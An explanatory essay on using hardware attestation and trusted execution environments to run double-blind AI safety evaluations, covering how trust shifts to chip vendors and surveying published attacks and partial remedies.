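# How hardware and cryptographic attestation shifts trust from human intermediaries to chip vendors

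## What does attestation put in place of a human intermediary?

Remote attestation is a way to check, from a distance, what a computer is running. A chip inside the machine produces a report on its own hardware, its firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) and the programs loaded on it, and signs the report with a secret key traceable to the chip's manufacturer. Whoever receives the report can check the signature without visiting the machine or taking its owner's word. Attestation is part of confidential computing, in which work runs inside a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Cloud companies offer it to customers who do not want the cloud operator to see their data. AI researchers have begun to try using it to let an AI developer show that it kept a safety promise without handing over its model, data or code.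 Until now, that has required an intermediary, a person or institution that both sides trust.

Suppose developer A has promised its rival B that it will run an agreed safety test on its next model before releasing it. A is the Prover, which has to show that it kept its promise, and B is the Verifier, which the evidence has to convince. The test consists of questions that B wrote, for example on dangerous biology, and a rule for marking the answers. A will not show B the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, because anyone who has them can run the model. B will not show A the questions, because A could train the model on them and the score would then mean little. Test questions can also end up in training data without any bad intent. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of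 the 31 models it examined.

### The human route

The traditional answer is a go-between, C. A gives C the model, B gives C the questions, and C runs the test and tells both of them the score. A has to trust C not to copy the weights, and B has to trust C not to pass on the questions. Both also have to trust that C ran the agreed test on the model A handed over and reported the real score. They have to trust C's staff and computers in the same way.

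These beliefs concern confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means that A's weights and B's questions do not leak. Integrity means that the right program ran on the right inputs and nobody altered the output. A go-between can fail at either one alone. For example, C might report the true score but carelessly lose the weights to a hacker, or keep everything secret but invent the score.

In practice, developers rarely give C the weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the usual choice as whether evaluators hand over their questions or the developer hands over its weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights to protect a test. Evaluators mostly send their questions through the developer's interface and rely on contracts and a promise not to log them. Public bodies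 do some of C's work. In a March update, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists agreements that give its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) privileged access to developers' models, and others that give it access to private test sets. Private evaluators are in a weaker position. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they have much less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. Rivals in countries that distrust each other may not find any C that both accept.

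### The same test inside a chip

Before A and B can do without C, they need a program that does C's job. The program takes in the weights and the questions, runs the model on each question, marks the answers and outputs a score. Both sides read the source code to confirm that it does only this.

They then use a hash to recognise that exact program later. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same string. Changing one character of the program changes its hash. A and B each turn the source code into a runnable file and hash it. Their hashes match only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same file, bit for bit. Trask and colleagues treat this as essential, because without it an outsider can tell that a machine is running some fixed software but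 not which software.

Hashes also let the two sides commit to their secrets in advance. A picks a random number r, computes c = H(W, r), where W is the weights and H is the hash function, and sends c to B as a commitment. B learns nothing useful about the weights from c, and A cannot later swap in other weights because they would not match c. B commits to the questions in the same way. The random number matters more for B's commitment, because without it A could guess a question, hash the guess and check whether the result matches the hash B sent.

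One party then rents or supplies a computer whose processor has a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter while it runs. When the TEE starts, the chip generates a new encryption key and encrypts everything the TEE keeps in the computer's memory, so other programs, the operating system and administrators get only scrambled data. Most of a large model's computation runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own memory, so the GPU also needs a protected mode and a report. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to offer these. The two processors encrypt the traffic between them.

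So far B has only the host's claim that any of this is happening. Bursell points out in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* that someone who does not trust the host with the data has no reason to believe its claim that the data is safe in a TEE. Remote attestation replaces that claim with a report signed by the chip. As the machine starts up, it hashes each layer of software before running it and combines the result with a running record, m₂ = H(m₁, s₂), m₃ = H(m₂, s₃) and so on, where each s is the hash of the next layer. The final value, called the measurement, depends on every layer and on their order. The chip includes the measurement in the report it signs.

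A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key made the signature and that the message has not changed since. In a TEE, the private key derives from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that authenticate the public key. Those secrets and certificates form the root of trust, which A and B accept without checking and on which every later check depends. The report is therefore only as reliable as the manufacturer's handling of its keys and firmware.

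B now checks that the report's signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate and that the firmware version has no known vulnerabilities. The report must also contain a random number that B has just sent, so that A cannot replay an old report. Most importantly, the measurement must equal the value that B worked out from the source code. A makes the same checks. Either party can do this itself or leave it to an attestation service, which compares reports with approved values and which the chip vendor often runs.

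A and B send their secrets only after this check. At start-up, the TEE created a key pair and put the public key in the report. A and B encrypt their inputs with that key, so only the program they have just checked can decrypt them. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that if a system loads weights or accepts data before the check, it holds secrets in a machine that nobody has verified. The program confirms that the inputs match the two commitments, runs the test, and signs a short result containing the score and the commitments. The TEE then shuts down and its memory key is lost.

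A and B depend on memory encryption and on a program with no means of sending the secrets out, rather than on C's discretion. In place of C's word about the test, they have a measurement that each of them can recompute. The chip does not supply confidentiality by itself. Confidentiality here also depends on integrity, and both depend on somebody having read the code properly. A program that copied B's questions to one of A's servers would still have a valid report, and the encryption would still work. Trask and colleagues describe a TEE that leaves remote login switched on, so that an administrator can change the code after the report has gone out.

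Reading the code is difficult when the code is secret, as the software that runs A's model probably is. Trask and colleagues propose that A redact the sensitive parts and that the TEE restrict those parts to a list of permitted operations, which includes standard arithmetic on arrays of numbers but not sending data over a network. B then knows that the hidden lines cannot send the questions anywhere, even without knowing what they compute. This protects B's confidentiality better than it protects the integrity of the computation, because the hidden lines can still do the wrong calculation using only permitted operations.

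According to Trask and colleagues, the arrangement still requires some trust, because the company that operates the computer and the company that made the chip could cheat by colluding, though neither could cheat alone. This requires less trust than relying completely on C, provided that the operator cannot break the chip without the manufacturer's help.

### What organisations have tried so far

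OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, ran the first pilot close to this example in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the set-up. The test ran in a protected container on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using an Nvidia H100 and an AMD processor with a TEE feature called SEV-SNP. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's questions. Each side also published a mock version of its asset so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real thing. Both sides then reviewed and signed the code, the inputs went into the TEE, and the result went to the researcher who had proposed the test.

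The whole procedure took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, which suggests that the human work in such a test moves to an earlier stage rather than disappearing. The participants also had to trust Microsoft's and Nvidia's attestation services, and the model's architecture was visible. Since no real secret was at stake, nobody had a reason to cheat. The pilot is evidence that two organisations can complete the procedure, but it provides hardly any evidence about how the procedure would hold up against a party trying to break it. OpenMined later conceded, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that the 2024 trial had not reached the central goal of protecting two organisations'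 actual confidential assets.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposed running safety benchmarks inside TEEs so that auditors and users could verify the results without seeing the model or the data. It acknowledged that the scheme still depends on the hardware providers.

The first evaluations of this kind to use real secrets took place in 2026. Google DeepMind announced in August that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, in a TEE on Google's cloud that used an Intel processor's TDX feature and a single H100. One test used questions on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. They came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Staff of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, encrypted the questions, decrypted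 the answers and judged them. In another test, the Singapore AI Safety Institute used a private set of prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

Trask and colleagues report several gaps. Rewriting the software that runs Gemini to use only open components was too much work, so some of the code was neither inspected nor restricted to the list of permitted operations; AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds of the operating system inside the TEE, because the build process takes private signing keys as an input. Google owned the model and operated the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the attestation report, although the design calls for each participant to verify it independently. The arrangement is still a real improvement on a no-logging promise for an evaluator who mainly worries that questions will end up in training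 data by accident. It is not enough for B, who suspects that A may cheat deliberately, because B would still have to rely on A at the points where attestation was meant to make that unnecessary.

Other institutions are taking similar steps. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell 2026) describes a service that tests medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code. *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (Collins 2026) reported in March that CAISI has an agreement with OpenMined, and NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards. The main obstacle may be size rather than speed, as the largest models need many GPUs working together and the pilot used one. Trask and colleagues, citing an Nvidia blog post, report that the protected mode slows computation by less than 5%.

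### What a valid report leaves open

Even if the chip is sound, the measurement matches, and B holds a signed result showing that A's model passed, B still does not know whether the test was any good. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), even robust proof that a model scores below some threshold on a risk test needs a separate analysis of whether that threshold addresses the risk. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific setting of the test.

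A skilled evaluator acting as the go-between can follow up on an odd answer and think of new ways to probe the model, while the attested program runs only the questions it was built to run. A and B could approve a more flexible program that lets B's staff send new questions as the answers come in, but A would have to accept that more information about its model leaves the TEE with every answer.

The measurement records what the machine loaded at the start, and it may not cover settings that alter the program's behaviour. Gloria Z draws on an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which emphasised this kind of gap heavily. Feature switches, environment variables and start-up options all have to be measured if they affect the outcome. If one of them made A's software refuse every question about biology, and the measurement left it out, the result would be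 genuine but misleading.

Last, B wants to know about the model that A releases, but the result concerns the model that A put into the TEE. The commitment fixes which weights the program tested, so A cannot later claim the score for different ones, but B still cannot see which weights A's public service is using. For that, the service would itself have to run in TEEs and produce reports with the same commitment. The reports would also have to cover the filters and instructions around the model, since these change its behaviour while the weights stay the same. Apple and WhatsApp already run private AI services on roughly this pattern, in which the user's software checks a report before it sends any data. Even so, Gloria Z notes that the operator of an attested machine can start a second, separate environment on the same hardware with another model, and neither environment has any information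 about the other. B's evidence would cover only the environments that A presented for checking, and A could serve some of its customers from others.

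## What must users of attestation take on trust from the chip vendor?

B's evidence about A's model is a signature, so B has to trust the company behind the key that made it. An AI server usually contains chips from two such companies, because the protected mode of an Nvidia GPU needs a TEE on an Intel or AMD processor to control it. How much B has to trust them depends on what each company does at each stage between the factory and the result B receives.

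### Keys and certificates

The vendor puts secrets into the chip long before A and B agree on a test. Nvidia burns a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture and states that it never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host machine. Intel burns two secrets into each processor. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study by the Greek security firm CENSUS, reports that Intel keeps a copy of one secret in a secure machine and no copy of the other.

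The processor derives the key that signs its reports from the secret that Intel does not keep. However, B accepts this signing key only if another key, the Platform Certification Key, has signed it, and CENSUS found that Intel can derive the private half of the Platform Certification Key. Intel could therefore alter a report and sign it again, and the chain of certificates would still be valid, though CENSUS calls this scenario malicious and unlikely.

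AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines the VCEK as a signing key unique to one chip running one combination of firmware versions, so the chip gets a new key after a security update. AMD's server makes the matching certificate on request, even for version numbers higher than those of any released firmware, so that customers can prepare for an update. To put the right public key in such a certificate, AMD has to know which key a chip will have after an update that does not exist yet. The most likely explanation is that AMD holds a secret for every chip and can compute its keys, although AMD does not state this. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) covers a second type of key, which cloud companies request from AMD. As the word "loaded" suggests, this key exists outside the chip first.

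AMD's root key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, which signs the chip's certificate. Nvidia's chain is longer. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's protected mode, counts five certificates between the GPU's current signing key and Nvidia's root. B can verify all these signatures on its own computer, but it cannot verify that a private key exists only inside a chip, because the public key looks the same wherever the private key is stored.

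### Firmware and the report

When the server starts, its chips normally load firmware only if the vendor has signed it. An Nvidia GPU derives the key for its reports from its burned-in secret and measurements of the firmware, so altered firmware would produce a different key. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on running AI in TEEs, the permanent device key then signs the public half of this new key.

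Trask and colleagues argue that such mechanisms limit how much B has to trust the closed firmware in AMD and Intel processors. A machine cannot misreport its firmware's security version, because the signing key depends on that version, and B can reject any version below a set minimum. They add that every user of the hardware gets the same firmware, so a server's operator cannot use it to target one victim.

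This is a good argument about operators, but it does not apply to the vendor. AMD ties the key to the files' version numbers, not their contents. If AMD signed two different files with the same version numbers, a chip would presumably have the same key with either, and both would meet B's minimum version.

The GPU's report also does not directly cover the driver, the program through which the operating system controls the GPU. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reports that the GPU still passed attestation with a modified driver. A reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of its own firmware, including the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not of the driver itself. CENSUS came to the same conclusion and warned that a malicious driver could tamper with the encrypted connection to the GPU.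 B has to check the driver through the processor's report, so the GPU's report is worth little without a sound one from the processor.

### Reference values, verdict and revocation

B computed the expected measurement of the test program but cannot do so for closed firmware, so it needs a reference value from the vendor. Nvidia generates these values when it builds its drivers and firmware, signs them, and publishes them in files called Reference Integrity Manifests. The values cover the GPU's hardware settings, firmware and start-up state, among other things, and one category is called "signed opaque data". If the GPU's measurements match these values, B knows that the GPU is in a state that Nvidia approves, but B must trust Nvidia that this state is safe.

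Most users leave the comparison to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which takes in the GPU's report, fetches the manifest and returns a signed pass or fail. Intel's Trust Authority can check the processor, forward the GPU's evidence to Nvidia and combine both results in one signed token. B can verify the token's signatures, but unless B repeats the checks, it has to trust that the two services did them correctly. Intel (2026) warns that Trust Authority returns no token if Nvidia's service is unavailable.

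The last step is revocation, in which the vendor withdraws a certificate because a key has leaked or firmware has a serious flaw. Nvidia (2026) runs an online service that reports whether a certificate is valid, revoked or unknown. In a sample token that Intel publishes, the GPU's certificate expires on the last day of the year 9999, so only revocation would invalidate it. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* also describes a warning for certificates that are on hold, and B needs a rule for handling them.

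AMD publishes a list of revoked certificates for each product line. Standard revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, but AMD gives every chip's certificate the serial number zero, so it is hard to see how the list could single out one stolen key. With either company, B can check that a status answer is recent and signed, but must trust the vendor to look for leaked keys and disclose the ones it finds.

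### The Census study

In 2025 CENSUS tried to find out how much of this chain an outside customer could check. Its engineers used early-access servers on Google's cloud that paired Nvidia H100 GPUs with Intel processors supporting TDX, Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines. They shared a first version of their report with Google and Intel for comment.

The engineers used published source code to rebuild the small Intel program that signs the processor's reports, and the hash of their build matched that of the version Intel had signed. They also predicted some of the measurements the machine records at startup, and their predictions matched the live report.

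The TDX module is the Intel software that isolates the protected virtual machine from the rest of the server. Its hash appears in every report, but CENSUS found no official way for an outsider to rebuild the module and confirm that hash. The field that should identify the module's signer was empty, and Intel said this is expected when Intel itself is the signer. Google offered a way to confirm which start-up firmware the virtual machine had used, but not the source code. CENSUS concluded that customers must accept that firmware blindly or do a lot of reverse engineering.

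Intel's combined attestation did not work on Google's cloud at the time, so the team could not get a single verdict on both chips and linked the two checks by hand. A program in the processor's TEE created a certificate and put its hash into the processor's report. The client checked the report, confirmed that the server it was connected to had the same certificate, and then asked the server to attest the GPU. The program in the TEE also chose the random number for the GPU's report, so the client had no independent proof that the report was fresh. The client relied on its check of the processor for everything it learned about the GPU.

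Some of CENSUS's findings are out of date. Intel now supports combined attestation for H100 and B200 GPUs, up to eight in one request, on customers' own servers and on certain clouds. CENSUS tested preview machines from one cloud company, and other gaps may have closed since. Its finding about Intel's certification key is more likely to still hold, because a combined token does not change who can derive that key.

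### One false certificate

Suppose A runs the test on its own premises and either bribes an employee of the processor's vendor or breaks into the vendor's signing system. A creates a key pair on an ordinary server with no TEE. It keeps the private key s and gets the vendor's signature on a certificate falsely stating that the public key p belongs to a genuine processor with up-to-date firmware.

When B sends its random number n, A runs a short script that writes a report R = (m, n, e) and signs it with s. The value m is the measurement of the agreed test program, which both A and B know, and e is a public encryption key whose private half A holds. B checks that the certificates lead back to the vendor's root, that the firmware version is acceptable, that n is the number it sent, and that m is the value it expected. Every check succeeds, although the agreed program is not running and no protected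 memory exists.

B now encrypts its questions with e and sends them to A. A decrypts them and can train its next model on them. A can also make up a score and sign it together with the two commitments, which it already has. B's questions are no longer confidential, and the result it received is worthless.

B will also want a report from a GPU, but A can plug in a genuine GPU, which will correctly report that it is running Nvidia's firmware. However, the GPU agrees its encryption keys with the software that drives it, which A now controls. The fraud also works if the processor is genuine and the false certificate is for a GPU. The agreed program then sends the weights and the questions to software that imitates a GPU, which can read both and return any answers A chooses. Because one corrupt insider at either company is enough for the fraud to work, adding a second vendor's chip does not protect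 B against the first vendor, and B must trust both.

When A hosts the test, A is the operator that would have to collude with the vendor, so B's protection depends on the vendor's honesty and security. If an outside company hosts the server, that company could use a false certificate to get A's weights too. A machine's owner may also be able to physically extract a key from a genuine chip and forge a certificate without the vendor's help.

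B would still have the false certificate with the vendor's signature. Proving fraud would require showing that no such chip exists, and the factory records that could settle this belong to the vendor. AMD's server does not store the chip certificates it issues. If a vendor instead signed with a copy of a real chip's key, the certificate would be genuine and B would have nothing suspicious.

### Other ways a vendor could cheat

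A vendor might cheat because its managers are dishonest, because hackers control its systems, or because a government orders it to, as Chinese developers may fear with US companies. Some of these abuses affect availability rather than confidentiality or integrity, so an honest developer can no longer obtain a valid result.

| What the vendor does | What fails | What evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
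| Certifies a key held outside any chip, or signs with a copy of a chip's key | Confidentiality and integrity | A certificate that looks genuine; nothing unusual if the key is a copy |
| Signs firmware that leaks data or falsifies reports | Confidentiality and integrity | The signed file, if an outsider keeps a copy and can analyse it |
| Publishes false reference values | Integrity, and confidentiality if the approved state leaks data | A signed manifest, if the vendor shows everyone the same one |
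| Hides the theft of a key | Confidentiality and integrity | Signed "valid" answers dated after the vendor knew |
| Revokes honest chips | Availability | A signed revocation, whose reason outsiders may be unable to check |
| Withholds the attestation service | Availability | Refusals and errors that the user notices immediately |

Malicious firmware leaves better evidence than a false certificate, because the file has to exist on the machine that runs it. But the harmful part can be hard to find. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Even a researcher who found a leak might not be able to tell whether it was deliberate.

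False reference values matter only if the GPU is already in a bad state, and somebody who had stolen only the key for signing manifests could not make the GPU load altered firmware. A vendor that controls both the firmware and the manifests can alter the firmware and then approve it. It could also single out one customer, since Nvidia's terms allow it to collect the IP address and the unique identity of the GPU with each request. A dishonest service could then check B's evidence against reference values used only for B, without changing the public manifests. B could expose this only if it had kept the GPU's original report as well as the verdict.

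The vendor can withhold the service without any technical trick. In 2025 Nvidia announced that it would require keys for access to its attestation services from 15 August and would slow down requests made without a key. The free version is only for research and development and comes with no guarantee of service, while commercial use now requires a paid licence (Nvidia, 2025). These are normal business terms, but they make A's ability to prove its honesty depend on a contract with a third company.

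Revocation could do more damage to A's reputation, because B sees only that A's chips have failed and may suspect A. Chips have already failed attestation for an innocent reason. Nvidia repaired some H100-generation GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changed their measurements. Several older driver versions did not recognise the change, so attestation could fail. Nvidia told customers that these failures were not security problems and advised them to upgrade the driver. That was presumably true, but B would have had to take Nvidia's word for it as well.

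### Partial remedies

B can start by checking attestation reports itself. *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, by Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and Nvidia, notes that customers can build a private attestation service for Intel's TEEs. CENSUS verified reports this way, using certificates downloaded from Intel. During the tests, it also found a bug in Intel's own service, which is a good reason not to rely on that service's result alone.

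Customers have less independence from the vendor when they verify the GPU. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* explains how customers can make the comparison on their own machines, but the reference values and revocation data still come from Nvidia. Nvidia also offers software, Trust Outpost, that stores both on the customer's premises, including for networks cut off from the internet. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says that customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get access to it. B's own service would catch a false verdict and could keep working during an outage if it had stored data. It would still accept a false certificate, as Nvidia's service would, because it makes the same signature checks.

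A and B could also agree to accept only exact firmware versions, which engineers call pinning. The manifests make this practical. A wiki page of the IETF, which sets internet standards, shows how anyone can list and download them, so B could keep copies from the day of the agreement. Pinning protects B from malicious firmware that the vendor releases later, provided that the report identifies the exact file and not just its version number. But people find flaws in old firmware over time, and the vendor can revoke a pinned version whenever it likes. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that users can no longer use a revoked driver or firmware version and must switch to another.

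B could also pin the chips, which means that A and B would record the identity of every chip at installation. A certificate for an invented chip would then fail. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, points out in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that checking serial numbers assures customers that their work runs on the physical machine they were promised. Pinning is the only simple defence against the forgery described above, and it stops working if the vendor has copies of the real chips' keys.

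Public logs are meant to guard against firmware that the vendor signs in secret. The vendor would add the hash of every firmware file it signs to a transparency log, which allows additions but no changes, and B would reject any chip whose firmware was not in the log. The log combines the entries' hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash remains. If the operator alters an old entry, the final hash no longer matches the copies that readers have kept.

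The operator could still show B one version of the log and everybody else another. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains that detecting this requires either readers who compare what they see or independent witnesses. It also describes logs that run inside TEEs and need neither, but here they would bring back the trust in a chip vendor that the log was supposed to reduce. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that even a correctly run log does not ensure that anybody has examined the firmware. The log mainly prevents a vendor from giving one customer a special version of the firmware and hiding it afterwards.

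Logs are more useful when people can read what is in them. If vendors published the source code and outsiders could rebuild the files exactly, A and B could examine the firmware as they examined the test program. According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), recent policy work, including recommendations from national cybersecurity agencies, treats open-source firmware as a prerequisite for confidential computing that customers can verify independently. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that all of a vendor's customers rely on one shared audit. CENSUS's success with Intel's report-signing program shows that this is possible for some components. Trask and colleagues consider trust in the vendor unavoidable for the lowest, closed layers, and point out that B already relies on the same company's root of trust. This is true, but a company that guards its root key well can still write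 bad firmware, and publishing the code would help with that.

A more drastic remedy is to prevent the vendor from changing firmware alone. A manufacturer could design a chip to accept an extra approval key at installation and to reject any firmware not signed with that key. If B held the key, the vendor could not change the firmware in A's servers without B's approval, even under a government order. A would be unlikely to agree if B's signature were sufficient, because B could approve firmware that copied A's weights. The chip would have to require signatures from A, B and the vendor. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for verification tools that can also enforce rules, under which several parties must approve any enforcement action.

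Joint approval would cover only firmware that the chip loads. The code that checks the signatures is part of the chip and comes from the vendor, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into AI chips. Joint approval would not stop a false certificate either, because the forger's script needs no firmware. It would also slow repairs. If Nvidia found a serious flaw, A could not install the fix until B's engineers had studied it, and B, as a rival, would have little reason to hurry.

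## Does attestation hold when the party being checked owns the machine?

In the forgery described above, A needed a corrupt employee at the chip vendor or a break-in there. In autumn 2025, university researchers showed that a server's owner can commit such a forgery without either, using equipment that costs less than $1,000.

Chip vendors designed server TEEs for cloud computing, where the customer mainly fears the host's software. Google's review of Intel's TDX lists the threats TDX is meant to withstand, and all of them are software, including a hostile operating system, start-up firmware and neighbouring virtual machines. The data centre's physical security is supposed to protect the hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks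 and six layers of physical access control. Attaching a device to a server there would mean getting it past the guards, installing it on a running machine and retrieving the data, and several people would know about it. The cloud company also has little to gain from stealing one customer's data and a lot to lose if the theft became public.

None of this helps B when the test runs in A's own data centre, where the guards work for A. A's engineers can practise on spare servers for months, control the operating system and choose which firmware the machine loads. A also gains directly from a false report. The closest existing case is a type of blockchain network that anybody can join from anywhere by presenting a valid attestation report. Chuang, Seto and colleagues point out in *TEE.fail* that such networks use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, while chip vendors rely on the operator for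 physical security.

### How TEE.fail works

An interposer is a device placed between the processor and its memory chips to record or alter the traffic. The TEE encrypts its memory, so the interposer captures only scrambled data, which should be useless.

Encrypted memory can still reveal information to someone who records it, because current server processors encrypt memory deterministically. If K is the memory key, a the address and x the data, the memory chip stores y = E(K, a, x), so the same data at the same address always gives the same y. Someone who records y cannot decrypt it without K, but can tell when a value returns to the same address. An observer who also knows roughly what the program is doing can work out which encrypted value corresponds to which data.

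This is enough to recover a signing key. Each signature of the type Intel uses requires a fresh secret number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the private key from the signature. The signing program uses the number to look up values in a table, and the researchers recognised the table entries in the encrypted traffic. They needed only one signature to recover the certification key, which B relies on when accepting an Intel processor's reports. The machine they took it from had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest rating.

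With that key they could sign reports on any computer, with or without a TEE. The Ritual engineer notes that one forged report received the highest rating even though its measurements were nonsensical. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The Ritual engineer says the attack takes about 15 minutes, while a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives a figure of three minutes. Either is negligible for an owner who has months to carry it out.

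A verifier relies on the processor's report to know which GPU is doing the work, so the researchers did not have to break Nvidia's GPU. They forged that report, then presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They ran two applications this way, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both passed Nvidia attestation while running without any TEE protection.

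AMD's newest processors hide the encrypted memory from hostile host software, but an interposer reads it directly from the wires. On such a machine, the team recovered a signing key from a program inside the TEE. That key does not sign AMD's reports, but A might not need the one that does. If A recovered the private key that the test program created at start-up, it could decrypt B's questions even though the genuine program was running and every report was true.

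### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two other interposer attacks became public a few weeks before TEE.fail. WireTap came from the same group, and Battering RAM from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, both work only on DDR4, the older generation of server memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5. WireTap targets SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs, and only reads the encrypted traffic.

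Battering RAM interferes with memory traffic through an interposer that behaves normally while the machine starts up and runs its checks, according to The Hacker News (2025). Later the attacker flips a switch, and the device redirects protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros. It also says Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for BadRAM, a related attack that the same team published in 2024.

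| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | DDR4; Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | DDR4; Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5; Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 |
| Access needed | Interposer on the memory, for under 45 minutes | Limited access to the motherboard to fit the interposer | Interposer on the memory for minutes, and control of the operating system |
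| Result | Signing key and forged SGX reports | Reading and altering of protected memory | Intel certification key, forged reports, and keys of programs inside TEEs |

The WireTap team used a forged report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain project, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. They advised such networks to stop admitting arbitrary machines based only on a report.

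### Failures in AMD's own checks

Interposers exploit a limit that the vendors knew about, but AMD has also made mistakes in the checks that are supposed to keep unapproved code off its chips. In February 2025, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, the code inside a processor that determines how it carries out instructions (CVE-2024-56161). A signature covers a file's hash rather than the whole file, so an insecure hash lets an attacker without AMD's key make malicious microcode that passes the check.

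AMD answered flaws of this kind with updates that raise the firmware's version number (Shen and Qin, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026). B's minimum version excludes unrepaired machines only if a machine running old firmware cannot sign as a newer version. In May 2026, Shen and Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed that old firmware can sign as a newer version on EPYC Milan processors, AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP.

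In simplified form, AMD's scheme repeatedly hashes a secret seed, t₂₅₅, stored in the chip, so that tᵥ₋₁ = H(tᵥ). Firmware version v gets a key derived from tᵥ. Version 5 can hash its secret once more to get t₄, but it cannot reverse the hash to get t₆. Someone who steals a key through a vulnerability in version 5 therefore cannot pose as version 6. Shen and Qin extracted t₂₅₅, so they can derive the key for every version.

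They needed no soldering. A flaw that AMD had mentioned in 2021, without technical details, let them run their own code on the small security processor that signs the reports. The flaw is in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture. They then found that AMD had protected the seed's storage against reading but not properly against writing, which let them deduce the seed. AMD published a security brief about the first step. On the theft of the seed, it replied that its internal expert saw no need for action because the attack depended on the earlier flaw. That argument is weak when A owns the machine, because A can load the old, vulnerable firmware at any time. B's safest course is to refuse all reports from Milan processors.

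AMD has been more forthcoming about another attack. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), which AMD published in August and credited to Shen, covers a physical attack that could run an attacker's code on the security processor. AMD put the attack outside its threat model but still fixed it, for most server models in November and December 2025. On Milan, the fix did not change the boot loader's version number, so requiring a minimum version would apparently not exclude an unrepaired machine. B would have to check a separate bit that AMD lists for this purpose.

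Other attacks published in 2026 also need only software. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) modified the motherboard's start-up firmware to misroute some of the security processor's memory writes. The table that restricts access to protected memory was therefore faulty from the start, and the team could forge attestation reports and read and change the victim's data. *BreakFAST* (2026) causes the security processor itself to make harmful writes. *Staleus* (2026) gives a hostile host read and write access inside a fully attested virtual machine. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues attacked another part of AMD's processors, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that their method can recover a private key from one faulty signature. AMD had released microcode fixes for it in July and October 2025.

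This series does not show that Intel's processors are safer. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to examine Intel's equivalent, but gave up because Intel's checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented, whereas AMD has published much of the code they needed. In April 2026, researchers showed that a hostile host can infer data from the way an Intel TDX machine uses memory. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) leaves the defence to whoever writes the software inside the TEE, and AMD's *TDXRay* likewise puts such techniques out of scope. A and B would therefore need both the test program and the code that runs A's model to avoid such leaks.

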